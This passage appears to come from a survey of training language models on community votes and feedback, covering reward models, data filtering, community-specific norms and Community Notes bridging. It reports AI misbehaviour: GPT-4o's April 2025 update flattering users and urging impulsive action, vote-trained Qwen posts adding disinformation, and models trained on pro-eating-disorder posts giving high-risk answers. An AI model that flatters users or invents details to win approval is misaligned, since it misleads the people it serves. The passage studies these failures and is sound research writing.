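The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Llama's posts became more accurate. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes from Llama's training run with a 22.3% rise in disinformation from Qwen's.

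With these corrections, the finding is more modest but still worrying. Misrepresentation and populism increased with both sets of readers, while the other problems depended on who was reading. Nobody asked the models to invent anything, but invented details made messages more appealing, and the readers had no way to notice them. El and Zou suggest that the problem might be smaller with real voters, who can sometimes check a claim or already know the subject. If so, votes from a well-informed subreddit would be safer to train on than votes from people who know only what is in the post.

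### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

This problem appeared in a widely used commercial product in 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. Users soon found the model flattering and far too agreeable. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the evening of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback and reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

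In a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

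This account explains how thumbs-up data contributed to the problem but doesn't prove that the data caused all of it. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI did not publish a test of the same update without the ratings. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive. The company had trained the model partly on user approval and then relied partly on user approval to judge whether the training had worked, and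 a check of that kind can't reveal a model that has become too good at winning approval.

### How a private rating differs from a public vote

A thumbs-up on ChatGPT and an upvote on Reddit both become a +1 in a dataset, but the thumbs-up normally comes from the person the answer was written for. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a business plan with an obvious flaw. They may give a thumbs-up to praise, and no one else will see the answer. If they post the plan on Reddit, they have only one vote on each reply. Other readers have nothing invested in the plan and may well prefer the reply that points out the flaw.

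That protects against flattering the person who asked, but not against flattering the audience. A reply that praises a subreddit's favourite politician can get hundreds of votes even if it is wrong. A model trained on those votes might learn to contradict an individual user while agreeing with whatever most people in the community believe. On community sites, the closest equivalent to a thumbs-up is Stack Overflow's accepted answer, which also records only the asker's judgment. But other members can vote on an accepted answer, and a programmer can usually tell whether the code works.

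Private ratings have some advantages. Raters don't see a running score, so they can't imitate it. They also rate answers that a model wrote, which are the kind of text the developer wants to improve.

Few chatbot users give feedback, however. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for it in the messages people send after receiving an answer. They used a sample of 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A language model classified about 82% of the follow-up messages as containing no feedback, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. On Reddit, by contrast, people usually show approval by upvoting, which takes one click.

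Users also complain when a chatbot is right to refuse. To correct for this in their training data, Peng and colleagues used a language model to find justified refusals that users had marked down. It found only 572 among about 186,000 examples. When they trained their reward model without this correction, its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on pairs where refusing was the right choice, and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless questions, where the right choice was to answer. The uncorrected model had apparently learned to prefer almost any answer to a refusal.

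So a third of one percent of the data largely determined whether the reward model valued refusals. Public votes could contain small groups of examples with just as much influence, and a developer wouldn't notice them from the overall accuracy. Peng and colleagues also found that feedback from ten times as many users produced a better reward model, even with the same number of examples. This supports collecting judgments from many people, whether publicly or privately.

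OpenAI could at least compare the ratings with reward signals that measured correctness and safety. Someone training only on votes would have to add such signals.

### Votes as a filter for training text

Developers have also used community judgments much earlier in training, to decide which documents to include in the training data rather than to teach the model which of two answers is better.

The best-known example is WebText, which OpenAI built for GPT-2 in 2019 by collecting web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma. The collection had about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. The karma belonged to the Reddit post, so a page could qualify because people enjoyed a funny headline or wanted to argue about it. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with pages chosen in some other way, so GPT-2's success doesn't show how much the karma rule helped. For GPT-3, OpenAI expanded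 the collection and trained a classifier to find similar text elsewhere on the web. It has published little about its training text since then.

DataComp-LM, a 2024 research project on training data, gives better evidence because it trained models on differently filtered data and compared them. Its best filter was a simple classifier that learned to tell good text from ordinary web pages. The examples of good text were high-scoring posts from r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations, and a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by language models. DataComp-LM kept the tenth of the web text that the classifier rated highest. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on that text got 64% on MMLU, a strong score at the time for an open model of that size with openly available data.

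The Reddit posts were only some of the classifier's examples, so the results can't be credited to them alone. The classifier doesn't need votes on the pages it classifies, so a few hundred thousand examples are enough to sort billions of documents. The filter remained in use after the project ended. For instance, the Allen Institute for AI took most of the web text for its OLMo 2 models from the DataComp-LM dataset.

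SantaCoder, an open code model from 2023, did significantly worse on programming tests when trained only on GitHub projects with at least 5 stars than when trained without that filter. A project's stars don't measure the quality of any single file in it, and the filter also discarded a lot of usable code. For its next model, StarCoder, the group that built SantaCoder kept the less popular projects and instead sometimes included a project's approximate star count with its code. The model could then learn from any useful information in the star counts without losing the rest of the data. This also limits the damage from bought stars.

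The LAION aesthetic predictor, a similar filter for image models, is a small program that estimates how much people would like a picture. Much of its training data came from DPChallenge, a website where photographers rate each other's contest entries from 1 to 10. It also learned from people's ratings of AI-generated images and logos. The first public versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained in their later stages on pictures that the predictor scored above 5, so the taste of DPChallenge's members has influenced images made by millions of people. Developers of open video generators, such as Open-Sora, have since used the predictor to choose video clips.

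### Do reward models still learn from votes?

Some leading open reward models now use votes as a small part of their training data, while others rely mainly on votes. Two large projects from 2025 show the difference.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and selected 26 million for training. Their best model trained on this selection averaged 85.8 on seven tests of reward models, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model they tested, which was almost nine times as large. More than 99% of the 40 million pairs contain prompts or responses written by language models. Fewer than 400,000 pairs were therefore written entirely by people, and any comparisons of two Reddit comments must be among them.

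The training data used by Liu and colleagues probably includes some pairs of Reddit comments. An early stage of their project used Preference 700K, a mixture of eight datasets including Stanford's SHP. FsfairX and ArmoRM, two well-known reward models from 2024, were also trained on this mixture. But Liu and colleagues had language models relabel the pairs they selected at that stage, guided by examples that people had checked, so a pair of Reddit comments could end up in the training data with a label that no longer depended on the votes.

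One good reason for the shift to text written by models is that, as Lambert notes, preference pairs work best when they resemble what the model being trained would write. Another is that votes are an indirect way to judge answers that are often easy to check. Information requests and programming made up 73% of the prompts that Liu and colleagues categorised, and for many of these an annotator can look up the answer or run the code.

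Votes are attractive mainly because there are so many of them, but in an earlier test, Liu and colleagues saw almost no improvement when they added 12 million unchecked pairs to a small, carefully checked set. Most of those pairs weren't votes, so the result doesn't show that more votes would be useless.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, found in *WorldPM* that more votes can help a great deal. They first trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. In the table, the first test uses people's choices between chatbot answers, and the second uses questions with a known answer. RewardBench and RM-Bench are broader tests of reward models.

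| Source of the votes | People's choices | Known answers | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% | 60.9% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% | 60.7% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| Stack Exchange's mathematics site only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |

Stack Exchange did best on every test, and votes on mathematics alone worked about as well as votes on all its subjects. This suggests that the model learned something fairly general, perhaps that a good answer is relevant and complete. Reddit's poor result may partly reflect how the researchers chose the pairs. They describe no rule about posting times and no selection of subreddits, so using SHP's methods might have narrowed the gap.

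Wang and colleagues also tested whether pairs with a larger vote gap are more useful. A model trained on pairs that differed by only 1 or 2 votes scored about 5 points lower on RewardBench than one trained on pairs that differed by 11 or more, but 4 points higher on RM-Bench. Discarding pairs with close votes therefore has no clear benefit on Stack Exchange, although the SHP team recommends it for Reddit.

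One study trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. As the data grew, models of every size got better at spotting answers with deliberate errors or irrelevant content. Only the largest improved consistently on mathematics, programming and factual questions. None improved steadily at predicting people's or GPT-4's subjective preferences.

Answer length explains some of this. Early in training, the model was right about 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer had won, but only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. As training continued, the second figure rose and the first stayed about the same. The model had started by favoring longer answers and gradually learned when not to. Many of the people and models whose preferences made up the subjective tests favored longer answers, so a model that relied less on length could lose points there.

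Votes were most useful as preparation for training on a smaller, more specific dataset, as Askell and colleagues had also found four years earlier. With about 7,000 pairs from trained annotators, the 72-billion-parameter model recognised the better of two programming answers 60.8% of the time. Training on the votes first raised this to 69.3%. With 800,000 pairs of other preference data, the benefit shrank to 1.3 percentage points, from 72.2% to 73.5%, and on some tests the votes made the result slightly worse. Developers with plenty of good preference data therefore have less reason to add votes.

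The team also tried the vote-trained reward model in Qwen's own RLHF process, and the resulting language model scored higher on all five of the company's internal tests. The paper's summary gives the gains as 4% to 8%, but in its table they range from 1.1 points for open questions to 7.9 for programming. This is evidence that votes were still useful to a leading developer in 2025, though it doesn't show that any released Qwen model depends on them.

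Other researchers use what communities write and ignore how they voted. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, had a language model turn reviews, forum posts and other web texts into questions that each text could answer. The same model then wrote several answers to each question, and a separate reward model scored them using the original text as a reference. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting preference pairs won 35.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, after an adjustment for length. The same training on a standard set of prompts, without reference texts, gave 26.6%. The original texts also brought the reward model's judgments closer to GPT-4 Turbo's.

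## Should a model learn one community's norms or a pooled standard?

Most of the reward models described so far learned from many communities at once. When those communities disagree, the norms a model learns depend largely on how much of the data each community supplies.

Suppose members of two history subreddits compare the same two answers to a question about the fall of the Roman Republic. Answer A is long and cites its sources, while answer B is a lively three-sentence summary. Members of the first subreddit prefer A in 90% of comparisons, and members of the second prefer B in 90%. The table shows what a Bradley–Terry reward model would learn if it fitted the data perfectly.

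| Training data | Predicted chance that A wins | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| First subreddit only | 90% | 2.20 |
| Second subreddit only | 10% | −2.20 |
| 500 comparisons from each | 50% | 0 |
| 900 from the first, 100 from the second | 82% | 1.52 |

If the two subreddits supply equal shares of the comparisons, the model learns a tie, which describes neither subreddit. With unequal shares, it always chooses A, which is right in 82% of all comparisons but only 10% of those from the second subreddit.

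### Separate models and a pooled one

Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, measured how much a model gains by learning from one community alone. They took 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, including r/AskHistorians, r/legaladvice, r/socialism and r/2007scape, which is about a version of the game RuneScape. Half of each subreddit's comments had scores in its top 5%, and the other half came from its bottom 70%. (An appendix calls the second group the bottom 30%, which contradicts the definition in the main text.)

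The models had to tell popular comments from less popular ones. The table gives their AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random popular comment above a random less popular one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT, a small text classifier, trained separately for each subreddit | 0.74 |
| ModernBERT trained on all 15 subreddits together | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned and shown the parent comment | 0.71 |
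| Best prompted model (GPT-4o, shown the subreddit's description and the parent comment) | 0.62 |
| DialogRPT, an older model trained to predict Reddit scores | 0.59 |
| Ranking comments by how free they are of toxic language | 0.45 |

Lower figures also circulate because Goyal and colleagues' first version of the paper, released in January 2026, gives 0.72 as the best result.

Training separately on each subreddit helped every kind of classifier tested, but the gain for ModernBERT was only 0.01, and results varied much more than that between subreddits. The classifier could learn most of what it could about popularity from the pooled data.

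The 15 communities may still want different things. A comment about RuneScape quests shows where it came from, so a pooled model can learn one rule for games and another for legal advice without seeing a subreddit's name. The separate models also did slightly better than the pooled one, even though each learned from only about 4,000 comments and the pooled model learned from 60,000.

The researchers examined which features a simpler classifier relied on and found direct signs of conflicting tastes. Polite and supportive language was the strongest sign of a popular comment in the advice subreddits, but it counted slightly against a comment in gaming, science and politics. Writing about oneself also helped a comment in the advice subreddits but hurt it in science. This fits the earlier finding by Goyal and colleagues that considerate comments did worse in most subreddits and better in a few.

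The benchmark is limited to comments from 2016 and 2017 and doesn't adjust for posting time. A subreddit needed at least 50,000 usable comments to supply 2,500 from its top 5%, so the results don't cover small communities. The researchers also left out removed comments, so a model trained on r/socialism learned which of the allowed comments readers liked, but not what moderators would forbid.

### Can a strong model work out local norms from a description?

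Nobody would need to train on a community's votes if a general-purpose model could predict its tastes from a description, but in *VASTU*, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini did this badly. With simple instructions, they rejected more than 80% of the popular comments. The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often marked down short jokes, swearing and references that only members would understand. Much stronger models now exist, so these results shouldn't be taken as the limit of prompting.

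*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 models on a much wider range of communities, with 12,149 questions from 6,919 subreddits. Each model read a profile of a subreddit and chose which of about four comments its members had preferred. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time and GPT-4o 39%, compared with about 25% for random guessing. Models did worse on subreddits with few subscribers.

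In another test, a model had to pick the right subreddit from a list, given a post, some comments and how the votes divided. GPT-4o chose correctly 84% of the time, but it did nearly as well without the votes. So it could recognise a community by its subject and language while having learned little about what the community prefers.

Recognising local rules also seems hard. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,371 rule violations from 1,989 subreddits and tested whether models could identify which rule, if any, a comment broke. GPT-5.2, which is newer than the models in *VASTU*, did only slightly better than a trivial baseline, even with a high reasoning setting.

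Examples of past decisions help a model more than descriptions do. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), one system identified the broken rule more often when it could look up similar past decisions. The gain was about 12 percentage points in six large subreddits but only 5 in a broader sample. Small communities have fewer past decisions to look up, and general models also have the least information about them.

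### Telling one model which community is asking

A single model can serve communities that disagree if the prompt names the community it is answering. In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) introduced community preference optimization (ComPO), which puts the subreddit's name before each question, first while the model learns to imitate preferred answers and then while it trains on preference pairs with DPO. The model can then learn that r/AskHistorians expects detailed answers with citations, while r/history doesn't insist on them.

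Their dataset has 1.37 million pairs from 187 subreddits in five groups. It uses the posting-time rule from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), a minimum score ratio of 2 and a limit of five pairs per thread. Subreddits about gender and sexuality supply 52% of the pairs and history subreddits 2%, so history would have little influence on a model trained on all the groups together. The researchers avoided this by training on each group separately.

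They first trained reward models with and without the subreddit's name, then compared language models' answers. They gave GPT-4 the subreddit's name and two answers, and it predicted which answer would get more upvotes there.

| Group | Reward model accuracy, without and with the name | ComPO preferred to ordinary DPO | Answer for a random subreddit preferred to answer for the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
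| Finance | 65.7% / 66.0% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science | 66.1% / 66.2% | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| History | 64.1% / 65.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 63.4% / 64.2% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% / 64.5% | 55.0% | 46.1% |

Including the community's name raised the reward models' accuracy by at most about one percentage point. It affected the written answers more, and a wrong name did the most harm in politics, where one would expect communities to disagree most.

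ComPO's advantage looks less secure in one set of results. GPT-4 compared ComPO and ordinary DPO each with a third model, which was given the subreddit's name but had no preference training. The two beat the third model almost equally often in every group. In politics, for example, ComPO won 62.0% of the time and ordinary DPO won 61.4%. GPT-4 may also have been judging by a stereotype of each subreddit.

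Human judges gave the method some support. Across eight subreddits, they preferred ComPO's answers in 46.5% of cases and ordinary DPO's in 37.1%, and the rest were ties. The difference was largest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. Members of every subreddit were hard to recruit, so Kumar and colleagues looked for people who resembled them, and only 58% of the judges had used the subreddit even occasionally. Agreement among the judges was modest.

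ComPO's results seem to conflict with those of *KARMA*, where a reward model given the subreddit's name predicted votes better but trained a worse chatbot. The labels may explain the difference. *KARMA* labelled single comments, so the subreddit's name alone could help predict a label. ComPO paired comments from the same thread, so the name helps only in combination with the text.

The community's name also helped less when the question already revealed the community. A question about string theory does this, but one about immigration could come from a left-wing or a right-wing community.

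### Learning from what a community accepts

These methods need votes, which some communities don't have. Paying outsiders to compare replies can be a poor substitute, especially where the subject is as sensitive as an eating disorder. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, propose using the replies that a community has accepted, meaning those that stayed up and drew some response. They assume that such replies resemble one another, so a reply that is typical for its situation is probably one the community likes. The method has five steps:

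1. A program turns each accepted reply, and the conversation before it, into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. For a new conversation, the program finds the most similar earlier ones (150 in the main test).
3. It calculates how densely the replies to those conversations cluster around each candidate reply.
4. It pairs up candidates and labels the one in the denser area as preferred.
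5. The language model trains on these pairs with DPO.

The density in the third step is:

density = average of exp(−d²/2σ²)

d is the distance between the candidate and one earlier reply, and σ controls how quickly a reply's influence fades with distance. Suppose σ is 1 and there are only three earlier replies. A candidate at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1 from them has a density of 0.70. One at distances of 1, 2 and 2 has a density of 0.29, so the first becomes the preferred one.

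To test this, the researchers applied the first three steps to seven subreddits in SHP without using the votes. The comment in the denser area was the community's favourite in 57% to 72% of pairs, depending on the subreddit. SteamSHP, which was trained on the votes, picked the favourite in 65% to 80%. The density method came closest on r/AskHistorians, with 72% against SteamSHP's 74%, though that test had only 164 pairs. It was furthest behind on r/asksocialscience, with 64% against 80%.

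Even a single community doesn't apply one standard to every conversation. Comparing each candidate with a random sample of the subreddit's replies usually worked much worse than comparing it with replies to similar conversations. On r/asksciencefiction, accuracy fell from 65% to 49% with the random sample.

These results are impressive for a method that uses no votes, but it measures how typical a reply is. The collection of earlier replies included both winning and losing comments, all with enough upvotes to get into SHP. An unusually good answer could therefore have a low density because few people write anything like it, and a reply with a common bad habit would have a high density.

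Gerard and Volkova then used the full method on communities without preference labels. They trained models on posts from eating disorder support communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialised forums, and from groups on the Russian network VK that document armed conflicts. They had three language models compare the results with those of plain fine-tuning, which only teaches a model to imitate the community's posts.

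| Community | Density-guided model preferred to plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 53.8% |
| Eating disorders, forums | 57.6% |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 56.9% |
| Conflict groups, VK | 55.3% |

The wins are narrow, and the one on Reddit is uncertain because the paper reports it as 58.8% in the text but 53.8%, plus or minus 3.1 points, in the table. The method beat the original model, before any fine-tuning, much more clearly, winning 72% to 81% of comparisons. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on the community's posts, with a smaller contribution from the density-based pairs.

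The method also has to choose a preferred reply when every candidate is bad. In one conversation, somebody defended buying the weight-loss drug semaglutide from pharmacies that mix their own version, and a member replied that nobody could guarantee its safety. The program's two candidates were a confused question about the shortage and a definition of the keto diet, and it preferred the definition.

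### When the local norm is harmful

In the eating disorder tests, the judges considered whether a reply was relevant and whether it sounded like the community. A reply that encouraged someone to skip meals could do well on both in a forum where members praise fasting, though support communities vary in whether they do. The tests didn't measure whether the trained models gave safer or more dangerous advice.

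Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, show how much a model can learn from one community's posts. They identified six groups of Twitter users who often retweeted each other's posts about dieting and body image, and fine-tuned a separate Llama 3 model on up to 10,000 tweets from each group. They then gave each model a questionnaire that clinicians use to screen for eating disorders.

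The model trained on tweets that promoted eating disorders scored 45 for concern about weight and shape, and its answers showed all three other signs of high risk. The keto and dieting model scored 33 and also showed all three. The model trained on critics of diet culture scored 13 and showed none. The researchers trained the models to imitate these communities in order to study them, and a model's answers can't diagnose the people who wrote the tweets. But the training used only the group's own posts, so a developer who wanted an "authentic" assistant for the first group could get the same answers and count the result as a success.

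A toxicity filter would be a poor safeguard here. Of the six groups, the critics of diet culture had the most toxic tweets according to an automatic measure. The filter could therefore remove angry posts against starvation and leave calm advice about how to do it.

Harmful norms can also affect a community's own members. A subreddit's votes reflect the preferences of the people who vote there, not those of members who only read or who left because they felt unwelcome. Kumar and colleagues warn that models like theirs could reinforce echo chambers and alienate members whose views differ from the majority's. Gerard and Volkova add that a coordinated group could change what counts as accepted. They advise against using their method across a whole platform and recommend human supervision in small, polarised or harmful communities.

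### What pooling protects, and what it doesn't

Pooling can weaken a harmful norm. Suppose 99% of the comparisons come from communities that prefer a safe answer 90% of the time, and 1% come from a forum that prefers a dangerous one 90% of the time. The pooled preference for the safe answer is still 89.2%, so the forum has almost no influence.

A harmless minority's preference would disappear just as completely if, for example, the 1% came from a religious community with its own way of discussing grief. Pooling weights preferences by how common they are, regardless of whether the norms behind them are dangerous or only unfamiliar.

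Pooling data from many communities doesn't reliably protect anyone from dangerous norms. If only one forum discusses a particular method of fasting, its members will supply nearly all the comparisons on that subject, however small their share of the whole dataset. Large communities can have bad norms too, as the popular insults and racist jokes on Reddit show.

A minimum standard therefore needs a source other than the vote total. *Let Community Rules Be Reflected in Online Content Moderation* (2024) describes three levels of norms that researchers have found on Reddit: macro norms that apply everywhere, meso norms that a group of communities shares, and micro norms that belong to one community. A developer could enforce a short list of macro norms for every user and let communities decide the rest. The two subreddits in the history example could still prefer different kinds of answers, but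 neither could vote for one that denies the Holocaust.

Some evidence suggests that this division is practical. Kachwala and colleagues found that models recognise violations of widespread rules, such as those on civility and self-promotion, more easily than violations of local ones. Somebody would still have to choose the list, and copying whatever most moderators remove would be a mistake, since on Reddit that includes criticism of moderators.

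A developer also has to apply the minimum standard before the community's preferences. If the developer added a safety score to the community's reward, an unsafe answer could still rank highly if it were popular enough. The developer can avoid this by rejecting unsafe answers first and ranking only the rest by local preference.

Current evidence suggests that combining local and pooled norms is better than using either alone. Training on one community's data fits that community somewhat better, but the measured gains are mostly small and don't justify letting a forum decide what counts as safe medical advice. They are a better reason to let it decide how formal and how long an answer should be, and how much evidence it needs.

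A general chatbot often has no community to adapt to, because its users ask questions without naming one. It still needs a default for taste and opinion as well as safety, and simply adding up votes would favour the communities that supplied the most data. One alternative is bridging, which gives more weight to approval shared by people who usually disagree with each other.

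## Can votes be combined so that agreement across opposed groups counts most?

When a community splits into camps, adding up votes lets the larger camp decide. Suppose 90 of 100 members upvote an answer and the other 10 downvote it because they find it insulting, for a score of 80. A second answer offends nobody, but only 75 members upvote it, so it scores 75. A model trained on these totals learns to write the first kind of answer. Bridging is an attempt to avoid this by giving the most weight to agreement across camps.

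### What a reward model learns from a divided population

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines reward models trained on judgments from people with different preferences, when the model can't see who made each judgment. It proves that a model trained this way with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average chance of beating the other responses and is named after an old voting method. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair is equally likely to appear, which isn't true of community votes.

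Suppose 60 people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40 people rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, so its Borda count is 0.6. B beats A in 40% of comparisons and C in all of them, so its Borda count is 0.7. The reward model therefore puts B first, although most people prefer A to B. If C weren't in the data, A would come first. The ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers people wrote.

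The 60 people could also make A, their preferred option, win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's count to 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that anyone who supplies preference data has this incentive to misreport.

In this example the widely acceptable answer wins, so preference learning isn't always simple majority rule. But preference learning ignores how much an answer matters to each person. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% each gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant brings an average benefit of 3.2 units, but 80% of the comparisons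 favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns not to mention it.

No method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because they don't record how strongly anyone feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that it could be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

Their own method has the reward model predict a range of possible rewards for each response. They tested it on Anthropic's data, where some labels marked the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, without telling the model which labels were which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. A version that scored each response by the bottom of its range did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only 2 percentage points lower. Scoring this way penalises responses that some judges would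 strongly dislike, without identifying those judges.

### How the Community Notes algorithm works

Community Notes, X's volunteer fact-checking program, does try to work out who disagrees with whom. It counts a "helpful" rating as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the global mean, and i_u accounts for the rater's leniency, because some people rate most notes helpful. The rater's factor, f_u, and the note's factor, f_n, represent viewpoints. Their product is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The note's intercept, i_n, is the approval not explained by leniency or viewpoint, and it largely determines whether X shows the note.

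The algorithm receives no information about raters' politics. It adjusts all these numbers until the predictions fit the ratings, so people who rate the same notes the same way end up with similar factors. According to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), negative factors in practice correspond to left-leaning raters and positive ones to right-leaning raters.

This simplified example leaves out the global mean, leniency and the penalties that keep the numbers small. Ninety raters belong to one camp, with a factor of 1, and ten belong to the other, with a factor of −1. The larger camp unanimously approves note X and the smaller one unanimously rejects it. Both camps rate note Y at 0.8.

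| | Larger camp | Smaller camp | Average rating | Note's factor | Note's intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note X | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Note Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

For note X, the intercept plus the note's factor must equal 1, and the intercept minus the factor must equal 0, so the intercept and the factor are both 0.5. Y therefore has the higher intercept, although X has the higher average. If 99 raters were in the camp that supports X and one were in the other, X's average would rise to 0.99, but its intercept would still be 0.5.

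This result depends on zero lying halfway between the camps. If their factors were 0.2 and −1.8, the formula would fit the ratings equally well, but X's intercept would be 0.9, the same as its average. The penalties on large numbers normally determine where zero lies. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) refitted the basic model to public data from the platform X and penalised intercepts five times as heavily as factors, which favours explaining ratings by viewpoint where possible. If one camp had far more raters, zero could still shift towards that camp and weaken the protection.

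In the original version, described in *Birdwatch* (2022), a note counted as helpful if its intercept was at least 0.40 and as not helpful if it was −0.08 or lower. Anything in between needed more ratings. X has since added conditions. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, a note's factor must now lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes strongly one-sided notes. The note also needs enough helpful ratings relative to unhelpful ones, and the system filters raters by their record and notes by the problems raters report. A note effectively needs at least 10 ratings to reach helpful status, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, a paper by X's own team (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

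The notes that pass seem good. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which 97% of the examined notes on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, and another in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Neither figure measures how many accurate notes the algorithm kept hidden.

To use this method, a developer needs to know how each person voted on many items. X publishes this information for Community Notes under anonymous identifiers. Only Reddit could apply the method to Reddit votes.

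### Training models to win agreement

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed using this kind of agreement as a reward for language models, and called the method reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). It would work as follows:

1. A language model writes a note.
2. A reward model predicts how different types of raters would rate it.
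3. The system calculates the note's expected intercept from the predicted ratings.
4. Training makes notes with a high expected intercept more likely.

If the system used the average predicted rating instead, the language model could earn a high reward by pleasing the largest group. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the name RLCF for a different method, which trains on preference pairs based on citations. Citation counts, like karma, add up approval whether or not it comes from opposing sides.

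Supernotes, a related method, uses predicted ratings to choose among notes without further training. A language model reads the existing notes on a post and writes several new ones, and a second model estimates how a simulated jury of diverse raters would judge them. Mohammadi and colleagues report that contributors rated the chosen notes significantly more helpful than the best human-written ones.

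AI writers have since become a large part of Community Notes. X admitted the first one in September 2025, but people still do all the rating. The largest, X's Community Writer, uses two versions of X's Grok model, one of which X trained further on Community Notes data. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, though its notes received only 22% of the ratings. Community Notes had 86% more helpful notes per day in September 2026 than before AI writers joined.

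These results are impressive, but they don't show how much the extra training helped, because Miller and colleagues evaluated the whole system together. The Community Writer also predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note, rejects many of its own drafts, and deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings. In describing the training, Miller and colleagues also don't say that the reward was a predicted intercept, as Li and colleagues had proposed.

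Independent comparisons of AI and human notes seem to disagree. In R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, 18.0% of AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months, and 13.1% of its 1,614 notes reached that status, compared with 18.0% of human notes on the same posts.

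The choice of posts may explain much of this. AI writers can write only about posts that users have flagged, which may need a note more often than the posts people choose freely. Li and Bakker compared AI and human notes on the same posts, but 66% of the human notes came first, and human notes collected a median of 51 ratings to the AI notes' 22. When they used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores, averaging 0.21 against 0.18 for the human notes.

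Li and Bakker also report that AI notes got better ratings across the political spectrum, but the advantage on a 0-to-1 scale was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters and only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. A writer can therefore raise its average rating considerably while barely improving its rating from one side, which is why RLCF would reward the intercept instead of the average.

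People and AI can also write notes together. Since February 2026, Grok has drafted some notes and revised them after suggestions from contributors. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes. The suggestions improved the notes, especially when a suggestion challenged the draft's main claim. Yet the notes reached helpful status less often than those written by people or AI alone, partly because they got too few ratings.

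### Few agreements and slow ones

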